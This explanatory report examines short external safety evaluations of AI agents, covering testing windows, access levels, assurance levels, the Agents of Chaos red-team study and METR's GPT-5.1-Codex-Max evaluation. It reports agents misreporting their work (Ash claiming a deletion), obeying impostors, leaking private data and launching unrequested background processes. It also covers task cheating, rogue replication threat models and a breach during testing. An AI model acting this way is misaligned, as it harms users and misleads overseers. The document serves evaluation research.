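# Short external evaluations of AI agent safety: what two weeks of testing can and cannot establish

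## What is a short external safety evaluation, and how short is it?

A short external safety evaluation is a test of an AI system that lasts from a few days to a few weeks and is run by people who do not work for the company that built it. Companies that develop the most capable models often invite such tests before a release. They usually report the results in a system card, the safety document published with a new model. Regulators and customers read those results as evidence about whether the system is safe.

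Many of the systems tested are agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps using tools such as an email account, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). An agent that misunderstands a request to tidy a folder could delete the files, while a chatbot would only give bad advice.

Some external evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI in its July 2026 guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI describes the guidance as the network's first best-practice document, and reports that members meeting in Seoul were still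 raising open questions about how to evaluate agents.

A typical test begins when the developer gives the evaluators access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the version it later releases. The evaluators usually connect through an API, an interface that lets their programs send the model text and collect its output. They give the model tools, write or adapt tasks, and let the agent attempt each task, often many times. Each complete attempt is called a run. They also spend time on elicitation, which means finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do, because an agent with poor tools may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. Then they read the transcripts, look for software bugs and refusals that distort the scores, and write up their findings.

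Developers want different things from external evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts third-party assessments by function. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests by re-running them or by reviewing the method and reasoning. In robustness work, they use their own methods to test the developer's safety claims. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Readers of a system card need to know which of these took place, because successfully re-running the developer's tests doesn't reveal what those tests miss.

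### Pilots, full studies and audits

A pilot study is a small first study that researchers run mainly to learn whether a method works and what a larger study would need. In a full study, they fix the question, the comparison case and the number of runs beforehand, and choose enough runs to get a usefully precise answer. A week of testing with newly written tasks is usually closer to a pilot, whatever its title, because testers spend much of the week finding out whether the tasks work.

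*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true. Measuring how often an agent leaks a password is therefore enough for an evaluation, but an audit must also compare the result with the organisation's claims or a standard.

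Outsiders do short safety work in at least four settings. The best documented is the pre-release model test, in which the evaluator gets one or more checkpoints and reports its findings, ideally early enough to affect the release.

In exploratory attacks on running agents, by contrast, testers work with agents that already have mailboxes, files and permissions, and try whatever they think might make the agents fail. This produces a collection of incidents but seldom a failure rate, because nobody fixed the list of attempts in advance.

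After an incident, investigators start from a harm that everyone agrees happened and work backwards through logs and transcripts to find out how and why it happened. They can say little about how often such harms occur. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the sort of event that calls for this kind of investigation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models carried out the breach autonomously in July 2026, during safety testing.

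Some evaluators work inside the company, close to its staff and internal systems, as Apollo Research did for four months at OpenAI. They can see things they couldn't see through an API, but they also depend more than the other evaluators listed here on the company's willingness to keep hosting them.

### Documented durations

Developers and evaluators publish durations only occasionally, and mostly for pre-release tests. One public tally is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research. Miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and refers readers who want verified figures to the original documents. The entries below are second-hand quotations from that post, except the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure comes from *Expanding External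 Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. Business days are calculated as weekdays.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Business days, roughly | Original document | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | METR report | miclchen |
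| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 5 | System card | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" | 11 to 15 | System card; METR report | miclchen |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | METR report | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | System card | Charnock and colleagues |
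| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR report | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | System card | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | US CAISI | One week | 5 | System card | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | System card | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 | System card | miclchen |
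| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | System card | miclchen |

The entry for o3 and o4-mini shows that such numbers can be ambiguous. Fifteen days and three weeks agree only if the fifteen are working days, which is unclear from the quotation.

An evaluator can have access to a model for longer than it spends testing it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is four weeks from first access to release, but only three weeks of evaluation. The difference mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, before a launch on 5 February, and has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It declined to give any formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have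 taken a significant amount of time to develop. This is probably the most informative entry in miclchen's post, because the evaluator itself judged that it had too little time to reach a conclusion.

The evidence that outside tests are getting shorter is thin, even though those in the table go from three weeks in 2025 to three working days in 2026. Many other tests have no published length, and the table compares different evaluators, such as UK AISI and METR, working on different models. Earlier releases do appear to have had more time, though the records are vaguer. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch, and Google gave testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro "a number of weeks". In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Their account fits a downward trend,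 but they have an interest in getting more time.

Calendar time is a crude measure of effort because it does not account for the number of testers. Microsoft's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put more than 70 experts on OpenAI's GPT-5 over several weeks, and three people could not do as much in that time. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, so its work hardly counts as external.

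### The 20-day norm, and the access that goes with it

Two documents give figures for comparison. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", which includes help with biological or chemical weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Developers who sign it promise to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these risks and evaluation methods.

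The other document is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to miclchen's quotation from it, evaluators often need at least 20 business days when the system is substantially new. A two-week evaluation has half that time, and UK AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 were 15 per cent of it.

Neither figure is a strict minimum. The Code gives 20 days as an example of adequate time, and AEF-1 qualifies its figure with "often", though Charnock and colleagues at one point call the Code's figure a requirement. The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Signing the Code is voluntary. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts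 who led the drafting say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

Time is only one of the things an evaluator needs. The Code promises "adequate access" as well, and leaves open what that means for a given model. Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with three access levels:

- **Access Level 1** is black-box access: evaluators send inputs and read outputs, but cannot look inside the model. They do get several checkpoints, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning before an answer), and the ability to switch safety filters on and off. They also receive basic information, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model.
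- **Access Level 2** adds grey-box access, a partial view of the internals. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail.
- **Access Level 3** is white-box access, with full use of the model's internal activity, along with complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

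They match the levels to three grades of practice in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their interpretation, and they say the Code allows others. Levels 1 and 2 both provide at least 20 business days, and Level 3 provides more, so none of the testing periods in the table is long enough for even Level 1. METR's access to GPT-5 might have been long enough if it lasted until release day, but public sources don't establish whether it did.

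Deeper access can partly make up for a short window, according to Charnock and colleagues. Next-word probabilities let an evaluator estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without sampling it repeatedly. But evaluators also need time to use what they receive, and a large set of internal documents is of little use to a team that must report within days.

### Why the windows are short

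External evaluations are short largely because of release dates. A developer finishes a model late and wants to sell it soon, and the outside test has to fit in between. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, an arrangement that Anthropic, as quoted by miclchen, described as "fairly short notice". A longer test can delay the launch, and it takes up the time of employees who have to supervise access, answer questions and guard trade secrets.

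A model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, as Charnock and colleagues concede, so an evaluator who starts early may test a version the public never uses. Developers can reasonably cite this as a reason to test late and briefly, but it is a stronger reason to repeat the tests on the final version than to fit all of them into the last week.

Evaluators have little bargaining power. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited API access and costly benchmarks to this dependence. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues write that companies grant privileged access under one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

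Rate limits further reduce how much testing researchers can do, so seven days of access can allow far less than seven days of runs. Researchers often share a single API connection with other testers, with a cap on how much they can send through it, and Axios reports that they hit the cap quickly. This affects agent tests in particular, because one run may involve hundreds of calls to the model.

Money is the remaining constraint, because larger tests use more computing power and harder ones need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

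Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, would have outside evaluators test models during training rather than give them more time before release. He argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, can already do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the threshold that matters. The Hugging Face breach is a strong example. Testing during training would also free outside evaluators from the launch schedule, though they would still depend just as much on the company's permission.

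### How much assurance a few weeks can buy

Accountants have long distinguished "limited" from "reasonable" assurance by how much checking supports an opinion. Brundage and colleagues apply this idea to AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, audits last longer and auditors take less on trust. The costs and dates below are Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible when |
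|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks, up to a small number of months | API access to several versions, chains of thought, filters on or off; some non-public documents; key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; logs, safety documents and decision records; interviews across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
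| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs a private set of tests, does limited red-teaming, reads documents the company supplies, and talks to key staff about who is responsible for what. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods, such as writing working exploit code. It should also reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, and basic failures in its safeguards.

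An AAL-1 audit will not find capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation to bring out. It cannot establish whether staff do what the documents describe, or uncover undisclosed systems and training runs. It offers no protection against intentional concealment, because the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. Even an accurate conclusion soon goes out of date, and it covers only the system examined, not the company. The paper's example of a suitably narrow conclusion is that, within a three-week evaluation over an API, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The duration and kind of access are part of that finding, so a headline that omits them misreports it.

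Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit in some other industries. They still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI because it provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. For the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples of AAL-1. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for outside assessment, but the paper sets limits on AAL-1 rather than overselling it.

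Most of the tests in the table of durations fall short of even AAL-1. One week is less than "a few weeks", and an evaluator who tests a single checkpoint through a shared connection has less access than AAL-1 assumes. Price may be part of the reason. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their estimate of $300,000 to $600,000, which covers anything from several weeks' work to a few months', so it shouldn't be converted into a weekly rate. Much of the expense of building a test comes before the first run, so even an evaluator with three days of access must pay it or use existing tests.

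## What can two weeks of testing establish?

A short test proves more when it finds a failure than when it finds none. Suppose a company claims that its agent never gives its owner's private data to strangers. One documented leak refutes the claim, however brief the test was. Even a million runs without a leak wouldn't prove it, because the next stranger may ask in a way that no tester tried. Language models also respond differently to identical requests, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated.

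This asymmetry holds for absolute claims. If the company claims only that leaks are rare, a single leak doesn't disprove the claim, and the testers have to count how often leaks occur. Clean runs also have some value, since enough of them on a fixed set of tasks put an upper limit on how often the agent fails at those tasks, but exploratory testing seldom uses a fixed set.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same asymmetry. A single break-in to a test server shows that an agent is capable of it, and testers can see this on the first day. If the agent doesn't break in, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools, so evidence that it lacks the capability takes much longer to gather.

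### Six agents and twenty researchers

An experiment from February 2026 shows that a short test can reveal many problems. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team set up six agents and let twenty AI researchers try to break them for two weeks.

They built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, files and scheduled tasks. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to Discord, and a memory stored in files. Each also had unrestricted shell access and could rewrite its own operating instructions. Every agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Most of the attacks came from people other than the owner,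 and the main question was what the agents would do for them.

The study began with a set exercise in which the agents received the names of lab members and had to find their addresses and send them a greeting. After that there was no protocol, and the lab members and collaborators who volunteered tried whatever they thought might work, including impersonation, appeals to guilt, huge attachments and instructions hidden in images.

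The agents were less independent than this may suggest. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, partway through the study. An earlier Claude model may also have been behind two of Doug and Mira's cases, because logs linked in the web version of Shapira and colleagues' paper place them on 3 February, two days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

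### What went wrong

In one case a researcher gave Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed on a public channel that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the relevant email, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under further pressure it proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked for and got confirmation, and then reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had only cut off Ash's own access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

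This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the agent's report was also false. A tester who relied on Ash's message would have recorded a successful deletion. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent's report did not match its actions, and they point out that people and other programs may act on such reports.

In another case, the researchers planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in a mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused an outsider's direct request for the social security number, but when the same person asked for the full emails, Jarvis sent them with all the private data unredacted. In a related test, Ash gave an outsider a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine unrelated to that person.

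Impersonating Ash's owner took two attempts. A researcher first changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and made requests that only the owner should make. Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name, saw that it wasn't the owner's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to give the impostor administrative access.

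In a milder case, the researchers told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The two agents kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), a modest amount roughly equal to a short novel. In a more worrying related test, the researchers asked Ash to keep watch on a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, although nobody had asked for anything permanent, and reported that the setup was complete.

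### Attacks that failed

Five of the sixteen numbered cases describe attacks that did not work as planned. One researcher tried to make an agent spread malicious instructions to other agents, first in encoded text and then in a picture. The researcher also tried fake system commands and tags meant to signal special authority, in more than 14 variations. The agent rejected all of them. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite assurances that the request was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away the bank account number, refused to alter it in the stored emails, although it was technically able to.

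These refusals are good signs, but the paper contains several reasons not to rely on them. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded. If the study had ended earlier or included fewer people, its finding on impersonation might well have been that the agent checks user IDs.

A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly dismissed the email as a trick, but they confirmed their view by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled. This would count as a success under a pass-or-fail score, even though the agents would probably also have dismissed the email if the warning had been true.

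Doug and Mira also separately received the same request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they used the same model. An evaluator who had tried only Doug would have seen a cautious agent. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and Mira said it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so they could not tell whether Mira would follow it in future.

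### What the cases support

The abstract mentions eleven cases, but the description of the procedure and the conclusion both mention ten. The researchers ran the eleventh after the two weeks ended, which probably explains the difference. In that test, they impersonated Ash's owner again and got the agent to send its contacts a defamatory message about an invented person.

Neither number is a count of unsafe acts by agents. One of the eleven is mainly a success, in which Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Another concerns the model's provider, Moonshot AI, whose service repeatedly cut off Quinn's answers with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about politically sensitive topics, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. That is a real problem for anyone who relies on the agent, but it is a different kind of problem from an agent deleting files for an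 impostor.

The two weeks of testing cannot establish a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues picked cases that each showed a different way of failing, and left out familiar weaknesses of language models unless they affected the safety of real users. They also did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Ten serious failures would be alarming if they came from 30 attempts but would mean something different if they came from 3,000, and nobody can work out which number is closer.

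The researchers said they aimed to show that serious vulnerabilities exist. They chose case studies because one concrete counterexample is enough to show this, while showing robustness takes extensive evidence. They compare their approach to penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find a way in before criminals do. They acknowledge, among other limits, that the system was at an early stage and that the experiments were simple and lacked scale and diversity. They also warn that an attack that failed in their tests could still succeed.

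The most important limit, stated more clearly in the web version, is that Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. OpenClaw stresses that its agents are not meant for use by several people and that untrusted people should not get direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers call their system "homebrewed". The abstract's phrase "realistic deployment settings" is therefore a bit generous, although people surely do ignore security advice. The study shows what can happen to agents configured like these six but doesn't show what happens to OpenClaw agents in general.

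Even a single failure needs careful documentation, as one episode in the paper shows. Before the deliberate test with Ash and Flux, two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages. If the researchers had written up the incident that evening, they would have wrongly reported an endless loop. Testers need a full log that includes what the people did, and they need to inspect the system itself rather than trust the agent's account of it. The owner who opened the mailbox inspected the system directly, and the team has published its Discord conversations so that readers can check some of the paper's other claims.

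### "Any system can be broken"

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that we learn little from twenty inventive people breaking six experimental agents in two weeks, because they would break almost anything given that much time.

Shapira and colleagues argue that some of the failures are built into current agents. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them, so a message or document can always introduce new instructions, which is known as prompt injection. If the failures are built in, one more demonstration on one more agent adds very little to what security researchers already know.

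Still, some existence proofs are much more valuable than others. They matter if ordinary use could trigger the failure, if a single occurrence would be severe, or if someone responsible for the system has denied that the failure can happen. A failure that takes months of expert work to trigger and does little damage meets none of these conditions.

The most informative observation about ordinary use in *Agents of Chaos* appears outside its numbered cases. With no attacker involved, an agent told to "check your email and respond when appropriate" kept replying to messages it had already answered, and the researchers needed several days of revised instructions to correct this. The attacks were also simple. The testers mostly used conversation, flattery and false names, and one of them overwhelmed an email server by sending about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, which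 anyone who knows the address could do.

Some of the failures were also severe. Losing control of an agent to an impostor or disclosing a social security number is serious even if it happens rarely. The damage was small because the social security number was invented and the machines were isolated, but neither precaution explains why the agents failed.

The study is weakest as evidence against a developer's safety claims, because OpenClaw's documentation had already warned against sharing an agent among several people. The attacks by outsiders mostly confirmed that warning. The same evidence would count for much more against a company that sold its agent as safe for a shared office.

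### From a failure to a repair

Developers don't need a failure rate to decide to fix a severe failure whose cause is known. The impersonation of Ash's owner, for example, suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. Shapira and colleagues expect this to help on Discord but call it a partial fix, because agents also work in places that offer no such stable ID.

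Another case points to a missing feature. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them used this to demand larger and larger concessions until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash then announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. Ash had no way to mute a channel, so even an agent with perfect judgement could not have kept that promise.

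Shapira and colleagues separate failures like this, which better engineering would probably fix, from those that may require a different design. Two weeks can be enough to suggest which kind a failure is, if the testers trace how it happened. The testers can say much less about which repair should come first, because that depends partly on how often each failure occurs in normal use, which can't be learned from the cases.

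A short test also cannot easily show that a repair has worked, because no finite number of clean runs can prove that the agent no longer fails. Repeating the original attack is necessary, but it only covers that attack. For example, Ash's check of user IDs worked in the channel where the researchers first tried it but did not help in the next one. A developer who had added the check as a repair and tested it only in the first channel would have declared the problem solved.

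### Whether a procedure works

Medical researchers have long run small pilot studies before large trials of a treatment to learn whether enough patients will join, whether they will stay to the end, and whether the staff can give the treatment and record the results as planned. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, has a separate extension for pilot and feasibility trials.

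Pilot studies are poor at measuring how well a treatment works. If 10 of 20 patients recover with a new drug and 8 of 20 recover without it, the drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, runs from about 21 points worse to 41 points better, so the pilot has hardly narrowed down the effect. It may still have shown that the clinic can recruit 40 patients in a month, which the researchers need to know to plan the full trial.

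Much of what evaluators learn in their first two weeks with an agent is useful mainly for planning. They learn how long a run takes, how often the software crashes, and whether two people reading the same transcript agree on whether the agent did something unsafe. A customer cannot judge from these findings whether the agent is safe.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield apply this logic unusually explicitly in their October 2026 proposal, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They are concerned that AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and that the people responsible for the code may no longer understand it. They want independent auditors to question those people, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If nobody on the team can explain an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depends on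 it.

Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company, so Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which a failed audit would have no binding consequences. At least two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the company works, so two weeks of access would run out before the first audit began. They would then carry out about two audits a week until they had done at least 22, making the whole pilot three months long. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the company's work on onboarding and access.

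Bodkin and colleagues chose 22 audits to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure if one audit in ten would fail. But their main outcomes concern the procedure. The two auditors, who grade separately before comparing notes, should agree on at least 90 per cent of their ratings. Preparation should fit the time budget 90 per cent of the time, and at least 90 per cent of the meetings should take place within the agreed period. The team would register these outcomes and targets in advance so that nobody could decide afterwards that disappointing results were good enough.

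The target for agreement may be too easy to hit. If nearly every team passes, two careless auditors will agree most of the time because both usually write "pass". Two auditors who each passed 95 per cent of topics at random would agree on about 90 per cent of them. A measure that corrects for chance agreement would better test whether the auditors are applying the same standard.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps in anyone's understanding, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work very well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. It could still establish whether the auditors grade consistently, whether the audits are practical, and what they cost.

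A pilot can also test whether companies will accept an arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR calls a pilot, can be read as a test of this kind. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered whichever models the companies were using, so it did not depend on a release date.

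Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which it could publish without the companies' approval, unlike in some earlier evaluations. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

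Four competitors accepted these terms, which is itself a finding that abstract argument could not have produced. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the window closed. Other evaluators planning something similar should probably allow for that delay, which was longer than the testing.

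Most of what is publicly known about the weaknesses of the process comes from METR. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company joined and then withdrew, just as readers of *Agents of Chaos* can't know how many attacks failed. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR flagged this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

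METR takes no payment for such work, but it needs the companies' cooperation, and it admits that this need affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but doesn't claim the pilot provided robust accountability. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

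## What did one two-week evaluation conclude, and what did the conclusion rest on?

METR, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025. It concluded that if current trends held, OpenAI's further development over the next six months would pose low risk of two outcomes. One is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise set off a rapid rise in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. METR regards both as precursors to AI systems taking control from humans.

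Newer models have long since surpassed Codex-Max, but the evaluation is still worth examining because METR listed what it had accepted without verifying, and enough time has passed to check its forecast.

### Eleven days in November

METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day it got access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI's answers to the most critical questions followed on 10 November. On 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

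METR calls this period two weeks, but it was eleven days, nine of them weekdays. The report's results come from after the bug warning, except where it refers to an early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days to collect its main measurements before the first draft, and at most a week before it published on 19 November.

Two days is tight but plausible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in such an evaluation should take about a day if nothing breaks. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, but METR could presumably do much of the preparation on the earlier checkpoint.

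OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) includes none of this. Its account of METR's work mentions two weeks and a "locked checkpoint", but not the possible bug. Six of the ten runs on METR's two longest tasks also used the early checkpoint, not the final version.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's main result was a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which means that METR expects the agent to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work alone.

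To get this number, METR gave the agent about 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and others take many hours. METR had paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest it relied on estimates. It then fitted a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions. In a simplified form, the curve is:

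p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks.

METR also estimated that Codex-Max would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 30 minutes. The two horizons imply a β of roughly 0.8. On this curve, the agent would complete about 91 per cent of ten-minute tasks and 29 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Success rates vary widely even among tasks of similar length. For example, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

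The 95% confidence interval for Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about double the estimate. METR computes the interval by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and runs and refitting the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

The interval does not account for some other problems. In its March note, METR found that only about 80 per cent of its researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true value. The suite used for Codex-Max also had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just six of them, as METR (2026) reported when it replaced the suite in January.

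The shape of the curve can also cause a better record to produce a lower estimate. When METR changed the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten out to account for a few failures on easy tasks. METR found a substantial effect only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

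Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures because the models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would shift their results in the same direction. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and its interval overlaps almost entirely with that of Codex-Max. Even so, the finding that Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5 is stronger than the finding that Codex-Max's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. In a January post by METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

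### Cheating and faulty tasks

Some agents pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. METR used an automated monitor to search 385 runs by Codex-Max for such cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's reviewers decided that 14 were real cases. METR counted those 14 as failures.

METR also reviewed failed runs by the earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks with problems, such as ambiguous instructions or missing tools. It kept these tasks in the main result but recalculated the horizon without them.

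| Treatment of the data | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included (main result) | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | About 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks removed | About 5 h 15 min (2 h to 17.4 h) |

The 14 runs were only about 4 per cent of those METR searched, but the choice of how to score them changed the estimate by around 40 per cent. Making both changes nearly doubled the estimate.

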